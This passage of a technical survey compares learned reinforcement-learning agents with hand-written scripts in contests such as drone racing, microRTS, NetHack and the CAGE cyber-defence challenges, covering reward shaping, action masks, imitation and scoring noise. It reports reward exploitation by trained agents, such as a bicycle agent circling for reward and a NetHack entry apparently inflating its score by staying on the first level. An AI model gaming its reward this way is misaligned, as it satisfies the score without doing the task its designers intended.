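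Sometimes a good choice of goal makes learning unnecessary. In *Tactical Reward Shaping*, Zhang and Rosendo (2019) studied the RoboMaster AI Challenge, in which small robots fight each other. They rewarded their robots for reaching a position with a geometric advantage, rather than for hits or wins, and deep RL then quickly found a winning strategy. But finding the way to a known position is an ordinary path-planning problem, and geometric search outperformed deep Q-learning on it by many orders of magnitude.

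### Why learned pilots won at drone racing

Drone racing is the clearest case of learned control overtaking classical control on real machines. The racing drones of 2019 used classical pipelines, in which separate programs found the gates, estimated the drone's position, planned a path and followed it. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes Swift, a 2023 system with a trained controller, as the first to outperform champion human pilots using only onboard sensors. The drone that won in Abu Dhabi in 2025 also had a trained controller.

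*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning with optimal control, which uses a model of the drone to compute the commands that optimise a chosen objective. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning's advantage came from a better objective rather than a better optimisation method.

Recomputing the fastest way to finish the race many times a second is very demanding, so engineers usually split the problem. A planner first works out a fast path, with a position for each moment. During the flight, the controller tries to minimise the drone's distance from that path:

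$$\sum_t \left\lVert x_t - x_t^{\text{plan}} \right\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the drone's position and $x_t^{\text{plan}}$ the planned one. A learned policy can train on progress instead. If $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate, a simple reward is

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

Between two gates, these rewards add up to the distance gained, whatever path the drone takes. The faster it flies, the more reward it earns in a given time.

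The two objectives lead to different behaviour when the drone departs from its planned flight. Suppose a gust pushes it half a metre off its path. The path-following controller steers back to the old path, even if a new one from the drone's current position would be faster. If the drone is slower than the model predicted, the planned position moves ahead of it, and the controller may cut a corner to catch up, causing the drone to hit a gate. The learned policy was trained from many positions, so it steers towards the next gate from wherever the drone is, without returning to a planned path.

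Here the classical controller had the wrong objective, because it could follow its path perfectly and still lose to a drone that took a better one.

Classical control can also work without a fixed schedule. *Race to Recovery* describes controllers that maximise progress along the centre of a track, which engineers have used successfully for drones and cars. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo, a learned policy with almost the same objective, progress plus a penalty for hitting walls, was the first to achieve superhuman lap times. The paper attributes this to the policy optimising the objective directly instead of through a planner.

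Racing suits learning in other ways too. A racing drone touches only air, so the simulator doesn't have to model contact with objects, such as a slipping cube, and the agent receives a useful reward at almost every step. The ranking depends on time, so small gains in speed count, whereas BARN gives full marks at half the ideal speed. Even so, a planning-based entry reached the podium in Abu Dhabi.

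## How far the training reward is to blame

Learned pilots won at drone racing with the help of a better objective, and a poor objective could make a learned agent lose to a script however long it trains. The best way to find out how often this happens is to change the reward while keeping the task, the algorithm and the amount of training the same.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero except at rare events, such as a win. A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback at most steps. The same game can have either. In NetHack, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses the in-game score as a dense reward for one task, while for another it gives the agent 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise.

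Extra rewards often help an agent learn. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, added them to a game of capture-the-flag, and the agent trained faster and played better. But extra rewards can also change which policy is best. The microRTS agent in *Gym-μRTS* earned 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat, but it also earned 4 for every combat unit it produced. Counting only these rewards, an agent that produces eight units and loses earns 22 points, more than the 18 it would earn by producing two and winning. The paper acknowledges that agents can earn more from such side rewards than from winning.

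*Action Guidance* (2020) offers a way round this in microRTS. A second agent learns from the extra rewards and guides the main agent, which learns only from the match result. The main agent kept most of the learning speed that the extra rewards provide, and eventually learned to win as fast as possible.

### A bonus that makes circling pay

A sensible-looking bonus can go wrong. Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can either finish or go back to A. Finishing earns 10 points, and every other move loses 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the finish, from A to B and from B to C.

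| | Original reward | With the bonus of 3 | With a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 1.97 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 1.94 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to finish | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Return from finishing at once** | 7.8 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| **Return from circling forever** | −100 | 101 | −100 |

The returns use a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$. Under the original reward, circling gives a very poor return. With the bonus, each lap earns about 3 points, so circling forever returns over seven times as much as finishing, and an agent that learned this task perfectly would never finish.

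Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

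$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem says that this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The reason is that the bonuses cancel along the way. Over an episode of $T$ steps, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy. The last column of the table uses potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the finish. The agent still earns bonuses on the way to C, but it loses 6 points when it leaves C, so a lap earns no net bonus.

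Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. *Ask the Expert* (2026), for example, trains defenders for the first two CAGE contests with a bonus whenever they choose an action that a language model recommends. This bonus depends on the action and is not a difference in potential, so bad advice could make a worse policy optimal.

A good potential is an estimate of how well the agent can do from each state. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and its moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly equals the total reward still to come. Such potentials cut learning time substantially. If the estimate were perfect, the agent could find the best action by comparing immediate rewards alone.

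Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. So if such a bonus lets a learner catch up with a script, the learner lacked knowledge, and its original reward already had the right goal.

### Five rewards for the same defender

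Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis made the most thorough comparison of rewards in this field in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026). They used two simulators, Yawning Titan and a faster version of CAGE 2 with the B-line attacker. In Yawning Titan, an attacker works its way along a line of 2 to 50 machines, and its attacks never fail. They trained 25 PPO agents for each reward and setting, and compared them by the average number of compromised machines per step. This count includes machines that the attacker took and the defender cleaned within the same step, which the usual rewards miss.

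| Training reward | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, CAGE 2 | Worst 5% of results, CAGE 2 | CAGE 2 contest score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | −1.37 |
| The same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | −1.01 |
| Only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | −2.25 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | – | – | – |
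| Dense, with costs for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | −0.99 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst outcome was the loss of every machine, and in CAGE 2 it was disruption of the operational server. The CAGE 2 version of the positive reward also required the attacker to be in the user subnet, the least sensitive part of the network. The last row shows a simplified version of typical dense rewards for Yawning Titan and the contest's own reward for CAGE 2.

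In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network were far better than the dense ones. With 50 machines, decoys available and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on either of them found the best possible defence, while none of the agents trained on the dense rewards did. The reward that only punished total defeat was the worst, partly because an improving defender is totally defeated less often and so has less to learn from.

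The differences in CAGE 2 were much smaller, but agents trained on different rewards behaved differently. The contest's reward deducts 1 point for restoring a user machine, the same as for leaving it compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on this reward mostly restored enterprise machines, which lie between the user subnet and the operational server. Agents trained on the simple positive reward mostly restored user machines and kept the attacker further from the server. They also used fewer restores, 66 per episode compared with 86, although their reward did not penalize them.

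Which behaviour is riskier depends on what the defender most wants to protect. With the simple positive reward, the attacker had full control of enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode on average, compared with 21.8 times with the contest's reward. But it disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. With an added penalty for disruption, the figure rose to 2.56. The worst 5% of results were also worse with the sparse rewards.

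Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default if they match the goal and the agent earns them often enough. They do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere, and they note that a network defender has an advantage because each episode starts with a clean, or nearly clean, network. The results from Yawning Titan support their recommendation well. Their claim of lower risk is weaker in CAGE 2, where agents trained with the contest's reward did best on disruptions and in the worst cases.

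The contest's reward also had the best average by the contest's own score. The best sparse reward was within 0.02 points per step of it and had a better median. The simple positive reward did worse, losing 38 more points per episode. Bates and colleagues think this is because agents trained with it sometimes let the attacker disrupt the server. But the extra disruptions they counted, at 10 points each, would account for only about 2.5 points per episode, so most of the difference is unexplained. An entrant who wanted to win CAGE 2 would have had little reason to replace the contest's reward.

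### The right reward, too rarely earned

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, includes a setting where the sparse reward failed. The defender could only scan and restore machines, and it moved before the attacker. The attacker attacked in 90% of steps, so the network could be clean at the end of a step only in the other 10%. With 50 machines, agents rewarded for a clean network had 12.7 compromised machines on average, compared with 8.3 for agents trained on a dense reward.

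The researchers then gave the defender decoys, which can stop an attack before it succeeds. Agents trained with the same sparse reward now averaged 1.4 compromised machines, compared with 8.4 for the dense reward. They could now earn the sparse reward often enough to learn from it. The 2026 paper reports that even without decoys, 2 of the 25 agents with the sparse reward found the best possible defence, while no agent with a dense reward did. The other 23 also had a good reward but never learned to earn it consistently.

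### Splitting the reward between defenders

Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, tried to give CAGE 4's five defenders clearer feedback than the reward they share. Each defender trained its own PPO policy. The researchers compared the shared reward with three alternatives:

- An individual reward paid each defender according to its own actions and the state of its own part of the network. The total for the team stayed the same.
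- A hybrid reward added a share of the team's reward to the individual one, in proportion to the number of subnets each defender guarded.
- A novelty reward added a bonus for reaching situations that were new in that episode or rare in training so far.

All three did worse than the shared reward, according to the paper. It attributes the individual reward's failure to sparse feedback, especially for defenders with little to do. Another possible reason is that a defender rewarded only for its own zone has no incentive to stop an intruder from moving on to another defender's zone. In that case, the individual rewards would change each defender's best policy as well as making it harder to learn.

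The evidence is fairly thin, because Rigoni and colleagues ran each version five times and published curves without final scores. The curves' caption groups the shared reward plus novelty bonus with the better results, so the bonus may have done little harm. But the study gives no reason to think CAGE 4's learned entries lost because their reward was shared. Even with that reward, the study's agents did worse than the contest's best entries.

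### Three different problems

People use "reward problem" for at least three situations, and only one of them is reward misspecification in the strict sense.

| Situation | Where it arises | Can it explain a script's win? |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy for the training reward is not the best for the contest | Possibly microRTS in 2021 and some neural entries in NetHack | Yes |
| The reward and the contest score agree, but both leave out something the designers want | CAGE 2, CAGE 4, NetHack | No, but it limits what the win is worth |
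| The reward is right, but the agent gets too little useful feedback | NetHack, microRTS, Generals.io, cube lifting, Flatland, CAGE 4 | Yes, as a lack of experience |

A training reward can differ from the contest score without being misspecified. The deep RL agent that won the 2021 cube contest trained on a cruder measure of error than the one the organisers used. After the Flatland contest, Jiang and colleagues' agent scored higher on the contest's reward once they trained it on a different one. Both training rewards were easier to learn from than the contest's own measures and still led to good policies.

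Contest and training rewards can also match and still encourage the wrong behavior. For example, NetHack's median score rewarded camping on safe levels, and CAGE 4 penalizes restore orders that never run. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in CAGE 2. More than half of the winning agent's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but only about one in 200 of these attempts targeted a machine where removal would work. The contest didn't penalize useless attempts, so the agent had no incentive to avoid them, though a real security team probably would avoid them.

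The same study shows that even strong agents can fail to maximise the reward they have. For the winner and another leading entry, 65% to 70% of restores were on machines where removal would have worked just as well, without a penalty. Some of these restores may have been sensible caution, if the defender could not tell how much control the intruder had. But the reward already favoured removal, so changing it is not the obvious remedy.

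When feedback is too rare, the agent's problem is a lack of experience. More training, easier starting positions, better exploration or a potential-based bonus can solve it without changing the goal. In Generals.io, the benefit of the extra reward for material gains shrank, as we would expect if that reward was making up for missing experience.

Frequent feedback can also be hard to connect to the right decision. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's training program skips a defender while it is busy and credits the rewards from that time to its next decision. The effects of a five-step restore may therefore count for or against whatever the defender does next. Nobody has measured how much this alone affects learning.

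In the contests covered so far, no script's win has been shown to result from a misspecified reward. The clearest test is PUNCH Cyber's pair of agents in CAGE 4, a script and a PPO agent, where the script also won on what was probably the PPO agent's own training reward. For most other contests, nobody has published how the script would score on its rivals' training rewards, so misspecified rewards may have caused some wins without anyone noticing.

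The 2021 microRTS agent's reward for combat units may have encouraged it to keep rebuilding barracks to no avail against Droplet, but inexperience with early attacks like Droplet's is at least as likely a cause. The training reward may also have hurt Kakao Brain's NetHack entry, whose Wizards received extra reward for killing with spells even when another action might have been safer.

Contests probably make reward misspecification look rarer than it is elsewhere, because the organisers publish a score that entrants can often train on directly. A company that wants a robot to deliver parcels has to write the score itself.

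## What happens when a learner is given the script's knowledge

If a learner loses because it lacks facts a script contains, giving it those facts should close the gap. Researchers have done this by masking actions, writing rules that choose among learned skills, training networks to copy a script, and letting a network correct a script's actions.

### Masks that remove illegal actions

A policy network gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

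$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$. This makes the probability of that action practically zero and raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose the parcel robot's network gives equal scores to fetch, deliver, charge and wait, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the robot is carrying nothing, it cannot deliver, and masking that action raises the other three to 0.33 each.

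The mask also changes what the network learns. Suppose the robot fetches a parcel and does one point better than predicted. Without a mask, the update raises the score for fetching in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.25. With the mask, the figures are 0.67 for fetching, −0.33 each for charging and waiting, and 0 for delivering. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this is still a correct update for the masked policy, but it gives the network no signal about the masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out the odd result that training penalizes a legal but poor action more than an illegal one.

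Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in microRTS. Their PPO agent earned a point when a worker picked up a resource and another when it brought the resource home. At every step, the agent had to choose the square of a unit to command, and usually only two squares held one. A random guess is right one time in 8 on a 4×4 map, but one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón compared masking out invalid choices with penalizing them by different amounts. A score of 40 counted as solving the task.

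| Map | Best result with a penalty | Trained and tested with the mask | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the largest map, the masked agent needed only 18% of its training to solve the task, while the other agents almost never collected anything. The mask gave the agent the positions of its own units, which a script can look up in the game, but no tactics. The last column shows that the agent still relied heavily on the mask after training. When the mask was removed, the agent trained on the largest map chose an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

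*Gym-μRTS* calls masking invalid actions the most important improvement in its experiments. In CAGE 4, however, *HiComm* (2026) notes that the official interface already supplies an action mask. Not knowing which actions are legal therefore explains little of the learned entries' trouble there, except that they get no signal when a defender is busy.

Even correct knowledge of this kind can slow learning at first. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, the runs with the busy signal were about 1,200 points behind those without it after 100 updates. By 200 updates, the runs with the signal were ahead in all four pairs. With the signal, KEEP skipped busy steps, so it had about 350 decisions per episode to learn from instead of 500. That may explain the slow start, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

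### A mask that contains tactics

Qu, He and colleagues (2026), in *HC-MARL*, put much more knowledge into a mask. Their CAGE 4 system has a commander at the top and seven defenders at the bottom, each guarding one subnet. A defender's network gives weights to 82 actions. The program multiplies these weights by priorities set by the defender's superior, then combines the result with a mask based on security knowledge. For example, if an attacker has gained privileges on a machine, the mask favours removing the intruder or restoring the machine immediately.

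This rule is nearly the same as the one in PUNCH Cyber's loop, which restores a machine if an analysis finds malware, so the mask is itself a small script.

According to Rice and colleagues, the system scored −388.5 without the mask and −146.2 with it in the team's own test. The mask cut the loss by 62% and accounted for the system's entire lead over the methods in the team's comparison. Nobody has reported how much the chain of command adds once the mask is in place.

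The score of −146.2 is hard to rank against other CAGE 4 scores because the contest has five defenders, not seven, and the score is an average over only ten test games. It also seems inconsistent with a separate set of trials, in which the system restored machines about 230 times per episode. Each restore should deduct a point, so restores alone would lose more than the reported 146 points. Rice and colleagues conclude that either the reported scores leave out this penalty or the scored games had far fewer restores.

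The comparison with and without the mask is more reliable because the same team ran both versions, but both scores may still leave out the charge. If they do, and the masked agent really restores 230 times, its true score would be about −375. The unmasked agent's true score would also be below −388.5, by an unknown amount, so the mask could improve the score by more or less than 242 points.

### A hand-written rule in charge of learned skills

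A person can also write the top-level decisions and leave the details to training. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) trained one PPO policy to investigate machines in CAGE 4 and another to recover them. In H-MARL Expert, a hand-written rule selects recovery if there is evidence of an intruder, and investigation otherwise. In H-MARL Meta, a trained network makes this choice.

H-MARL Expert, which chooses between skills using a hand-written rule, scored −129.53, about 52 points better than H-MARL Meta, which learns how to choose and scored −181.62. An agent with a single policy scored −179.8, so dividing the job into skills helped only when a person wrote the rule for choosing between them. Some of the 52-point gap could be luck in training, since KEEP's final scores differed by 127 points between random seeds.

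The audit by Rice and colleagues suggests how the rule may help. In it, 75% of H-MARL Expert's recovery actions were used on machines the intruder held, compared with at most 33% of KEEP's. H-MARL Expert sent 37 restore orders per episode, while KEEP sent 77. At one point per order, that difference accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two agents' scores. But KEEP differs from H-MARL Expert in many other ways, so the rule may not be the only reason for the gap.

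Singh and colleagues then added a skill that controls traffic between parts of the network. They had no rule for when to use it that was as clear as "recover if there is evidence of an intruder", so their hand-written master split its choices at random, 75% to 25%. Its results became unstable, and the learned master did better. When the researchers removed the penalty for users who cannot reach a service, the hand-written master's results became stable again. Blocking traffic at the wrong moment cuts off users, so choosing at random lowers the score while that penalty applies.

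This result shows the limit of giving a learner the script's knowledge. "Recover if there is evidence" is a good rule that anyone in security could write down. But the right moment to block traffic depends on the mission, the users and the intruder, and in this experiment the trained network found a better answer than the researchers had.

### RAPH: everything scripted except fighting

RAPH, the best entry in the neural track of the NetHack Challenge, relies much more on a hand-written master program. At each step, the program updates its map of the dungeon and measures the distance to the nearest monster. If the monster is close enough, a trained network takes over. Otherwise the program goes through a list of hand-written skills, such as eating and exploring, and runs the first one that applies.

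The network chooses among 19 actions: eight for moving or striking, eight for shooting, and one each for waiting, praying and writing "Elbereth". Its inputs are features of the map, the monsters and the character's health, which hand-written code extracts from the screen. For training, the team joined the stretches of play with a hostile monster in view and skipped the rest. The network therefore did not have to learn how to explore or eat, and fewer uneventful steps separated its decisions from their results.

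RAPH's network was based on the organisers' baseline agent, so comparing their scores gives a rough estimate of how much the scripted skills and the easier learning problem helped. Hambro and colleagues report that RAPH, the best neural entry, had nearly five times the median score of their 2020 baseline. Working back from AutoAscend's median of about 5,300 gives a median of about 1,800 for RAPH and about 400 for the baseline. The scripted skills and the easier learning problem can therefore account for at most about 30% of the gap in points between the baseline and AutoAscend. The true share is probably smaller, because RAPH also seems to have gained points by staying on the first level and ending games early.

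The remaining gap does not show that the trained fighter was bad, because AutoAscend's hand-written skills were also more elaborate than RAPH's, and nobody has tried RAPH's fighter inside AutoAscend. The AutoAscend team suggested training a network to choose among their script's 34 combat actions, which would be a clean test because every other routine would stay the same.

### Copying AutoAscend

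A learner can also acquire a script's knowledge from examples of its play. In *imitation learning*, a network learns to predict AutoAscend's next keystroke from the screen, and AutoAscend can play as many games as the training requires. This method needs no reward or exploration, so the network doesn't have to discover actions such as throwing a dagger by trial and error.

For *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded more than 100,000 games played by AutoAscend, after changing its code to log which strategy it was using at each moment. A network could then learn to predict the strategy first and the keystroke second. With this training and a better network, their agents beat the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 127% among those trained only on recordings, and by 25% among those that could also practise in the game. They still scored well below AutoAscend,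 and the researchers concluded that larger networks and more data would not be enough to close the gap.

Copying AutoAscend is hard for two reasons. The first is that small errors add up over a long game. A network that presses the same key as AutoAscend 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 keystrokes without a difference, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that AutoAscend would have avoided, where the recordings contain few examples of what to do. The second reason is that AutoAscend also acts on its record of the game, which is not on the screen. The current screen doesn't show when the character last prayed, for example, so the network needs a memory and has to learn from the examples what to store in it.

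Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about larger networks. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, they trained networks on AutoAscend's games and found that scores rose smoothly with the amount of computation. Their largest agents scored about 1.5 times as much as earlier ones. The smooth rise is compatible with the other paper's conclusion, because matching the script may take an impractical amount of computation.

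Practice with deep RL can improve an agent trained by imitation, but it can also ruin it. A NetHack character starts on the first level, so early practice mainly adapts the network to that level. By the time the agent goes deeper, it may have forgotten what it had copied about the deeper levels. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, started with a network trained to copy AutoAscend and penalised it during practice for moving too far from what it had learned. The best score for a neural agent playing a human Monk rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000.

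That figure is higher than AutoAscend's median of 5,300, but AutoAscend's median covers all the characters, and the Monk is one of the easy ones. Forgetting may also explain why Goodfriend's copy of Mayari got worse with PPO training on the largest microRTS map.

### Adding a correction to a script

If an action is a number, such as the speed of a motor, a network can learn to adjust the script's choice instead of replacing it. This is *residual learning*. With observation $o$, script $h$ and network $f_\theta$, the action is

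$$a = h(o) + f_\theta(o)$$

The network's corrections to the script are close to zero at the start, so the robot behaves like the script from its first attempt. It then tries variations on behaviour that already works, which is a big advantage on real hardware, where every attempt takes time. The team that won the 2020 cube-lifting contest added such corrections to its hand-written movements.

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) used the method in *TossingBot*, a robot arm that picks up objects and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. The script is a formula from school physics. For a throw at 45° to a target at the same height and a distance $d$, the right speed is $\sqrt{gd}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives 3.13 metres a second for a target one metre away.

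The formula for the throwing speed ignores air resistance and how the gripper holds the object. A screwdriver held by one end flies differently from a ball. The network takes an image of the object and adds a correction to the formula's speed. It learns this correction from where earlier throws landed. About 85% of throws hit the right box. The formula alone did worse, as did a network that predicted the whole speed without it. This is learning from trial and error, though not deep RL in the usual sense, since each throw gives an immediate result and no later decision depends on it.

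Residual learning suits a script that is nearly right. If the robot has picked up the wrong object, a small correction to the throwing speed won't help. The formula doesn't apply directly to a choice between analysing and restoring a machine, because that choice has no number to adjust. Instead, a program can add the network's score for each action to the script's score, which is roughly how HC-MARL combines its network with its mask.

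### Is a learner with this much help still evidence for learning?

An agent with tactics in its mask could be seen as a script with a network attached, whose success shouldn't be credited to learning. For HC-MARL, this objection is a serious one. PUNCH Cyber's loop uses nearly the same rule as the mask, has no trained part, and scored −142.72, about the same as HC-MARL's −146.2. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the network may contribute very little. Testing this would require running the mask with random choices in place of the network's.

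A tester can check how much the learned part of any hybrid agent contributes by keeping the hand-written part, replacing the learned part with something simple and seeing how much the score falls. Castagna and colleagues did this with their railway agent's departure network and found that the network was clearly useful. The same test would suit the winner of the vehicle routing contest.

The objection is much weaker for masks that only remove illegal actions. A script's author reads the rules before writing any code, and nobody counts that against the script. A learner that has to discover the rules by trying illegal actions is handicapped in the same way as a NetHack agent that has to press raw keys.

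### How much of the gap the knowledge closes

| Knowledge supplied | Task | Score without it | Score with it | Best comparable script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which squares hold the agent's units | microRTS harvesting, 24×24 map | 0.5 | 40 | – |
| Recover machines that show signs of an intruder (mask) | CAGE 4 with seven defenders | −388.5 | −146.2 | −142.72, with five defenders |
| When to investigate and when to recover (master) | CAGE 4 | −181.62 | −129.53 | −142.72 |
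| Everything except fighting | NetHack, median score | about 400 | about 1,800 | about 5,300 |

The script in both CAGE 4 rows is PUNCH Cyber's, the best one whose workings are public. H-MARL Meta trailed it by 39 points, while H-MARL Expert, with one good rule added, beat it by 13 but still fell short of the contest's winning score of −113.81. In NetHack, most of the gap between the learner and AutoAscend remained even with a large amount of hand-written code. A likely reason is that AutoAscend's advantage is spread over hundreds of small routines, while most of the knowledge in a good CAGE 4 script comes down to a few facts about evidence and recovery.

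More training can help a learner about as much as added knowledge. Between 400 and 2,000 updates, the three KEEP runs that Rice and colleagues continued improved by 136, 166 and 234 points without any new knowledge. HC-MARL's mask added 242 points. As with the ten-step lock, either knowledge or practice would work, but a person can write the mask's rule in a few minutes, while the extra training took 8,000 episodes per run.

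The table has no figures for imitation and residual learning because the studies of AutoAscend's games used different characters and measures, and there was no competition for the throwing robot. Nobody has tested whether the same NetHack learner improves more from added knowledge or from extra training when both use equal resources, so the data do not show which would bring it level with AutoAscend sooner.

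## How contest design and scoring change the ranking

In CAGE 4, H-MARL Expert scored 13 points more than PUNCH Cyber's better script, and that script beat KEEP by 51. The way a contest keeps score can produce gaps of this size. The best available evidence on how much of a ranking the contest itself can explain comes from Rice and colleagues' audit of CAGE 4. They recorded what the defenders did at each step and, in some tests, which machines the intruder actually controlled.

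### An order that disappears but still costs a point

In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers tell entrants that a defender must finish one action before it starts another. The simulator does not enforce this. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes an order for each defender and checks that the order is valid.
2. If the defender is free, the action starts. If the defender is busy, the simulator discards the new order, without queuing it or reporting an error.
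3. It logs the busy defender's action as "Sleep", so the log contains no trace of the discarded order.
4. It adds up the usual penalties, then deducts one point for every restore order it received, including the discarded ones.

Restoring is the only defensive action with such a charge, and the organisers' reward tables do not list it.

Suppose a defender orders a restore of machine A at step 10, which keeps the defender busy through step 14. If it orders a restore of machine B at each of steps 11 to 14, the simulator discards all four orders, and the team loses five points for one restored machine. If it waits until step 15 to order the restore of B, both machines are restored and the team loses two points.

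When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check for whether a defender is busy, KEEP sent 181 restore orders per episode instead of 77. The extra orders account for its entire loss of 99.58 points. H-MARL Expert lost 145.98 points, although it carried out the same actions as before at every step of all 100 episodes.

Even a defender that always waits loses points for its restores, and these penalties make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. Without them, KEEP's contest score would be about −116 instead of −193.68. PUNCH Cyber's better script would also gain a point per restore, so it would stay ahead of KEEP only if it orders at least 27 restores per episode. PUNCH Cyber does not report the number, but the script probably orders that many, since H-MARL Expert orders 37.

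The unlisted penalty may even have helped the learned agents. A learner loses points to it in training and can adapt, while a programmer who relies on the reward tables does not know it exists. Kiely and colleagues designed the contest to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they had no obvious reason to favour scripts.

### A rule that knows where the intruder is

Rice and colleagues also added a hand-written rule that overrides KEEP. Whenever a defender has a machine with an intruder on it, the rule triggers a restore. Otherwise, KEEP chooses the defender's action. The rule uses the simulator's true state, which no entrant had, so it is a test of the scoring and could not have been entered in the contest.

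When the rule ignored whether defenders were busy, it sent 402 restore orders per episode, but only about 74 took effect. It scored −520.29, compared with −187.32 for KEEP alone on the same networks. When it waited for defenders to be free, it scored only 5.5 points below KEEP, a difference well within the noise. Both versions carried out the same actions in every episode, so the 327-point gap between them comes entirely from penalties for discarded orders.

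The first score alone is not enough to conclude that a rule with perfect information defends far worse than a learned agent. But the second score is not very good either. PUNCH Cyber's loop scored −142.72 even though it has to search for the intruder. Knowing where the intruder is evidently does not guarantee a good score, although about a third of the restores in this test were KEEP's own choices.

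### How much of a score is luck

KEEP draws each action at random from its learned probabilities, so its score varies even on the same network. *Let's Play Again* (2019) had already drawn attention to this kind of variation in agents that play Atari games. Under contest conditions, KEEP's scores for single episodes have a standard deviation of about 63 points, so the standard error of a 100-episode average is

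$$\frac{63}{\sqrt{100}} = 6.3$$

First and second place were 4.65 points apart. If those two entries were equally good and as variable as KEEP, a gap at least this large would appear about 60% of the time. For a gap of $\Delta$ points to equal two standard errors, each entry has to play

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

episodes, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one episode. With $\sigma = 63$, a 20-point gap needs 79 episodes and a 5-point gap needs 1,270. The contest's 100 episodes were therefore enough to separate PUNCH Cyber's better script from KEEP, but not to pick a winner.

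Testing every entry on the same networks would help only a little, because 88.9% of the variance comes from KEEP's own random choices. The CAGE 2 organisers published confidence intervals, while the CAGE 4 leaderboard gives one average per entry.

How a trained policy chooses its actions can affect its score far more than this noise does. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −552.22 without random sampling. A published score therefore means little without the action-selection method, which the CAGE 4 leaderboard does not list.

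### One trained agent is not a method

A contest ranks individual agents, but people use the result to judge the methods behind them. Judging a method requires several training runs, because chance affects what an agent learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with an older relative of PPO, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results looked like those of two different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep RL papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

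Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that a reliable comparison of median scores would take 50 to 100 runs, far more than is practical for most research projects. They also found that one ranking depended on how scores were reported. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, because CURL's published results used the highest scores reached instead of the final ones. When both were scored the same way, DER did much better than CURL.

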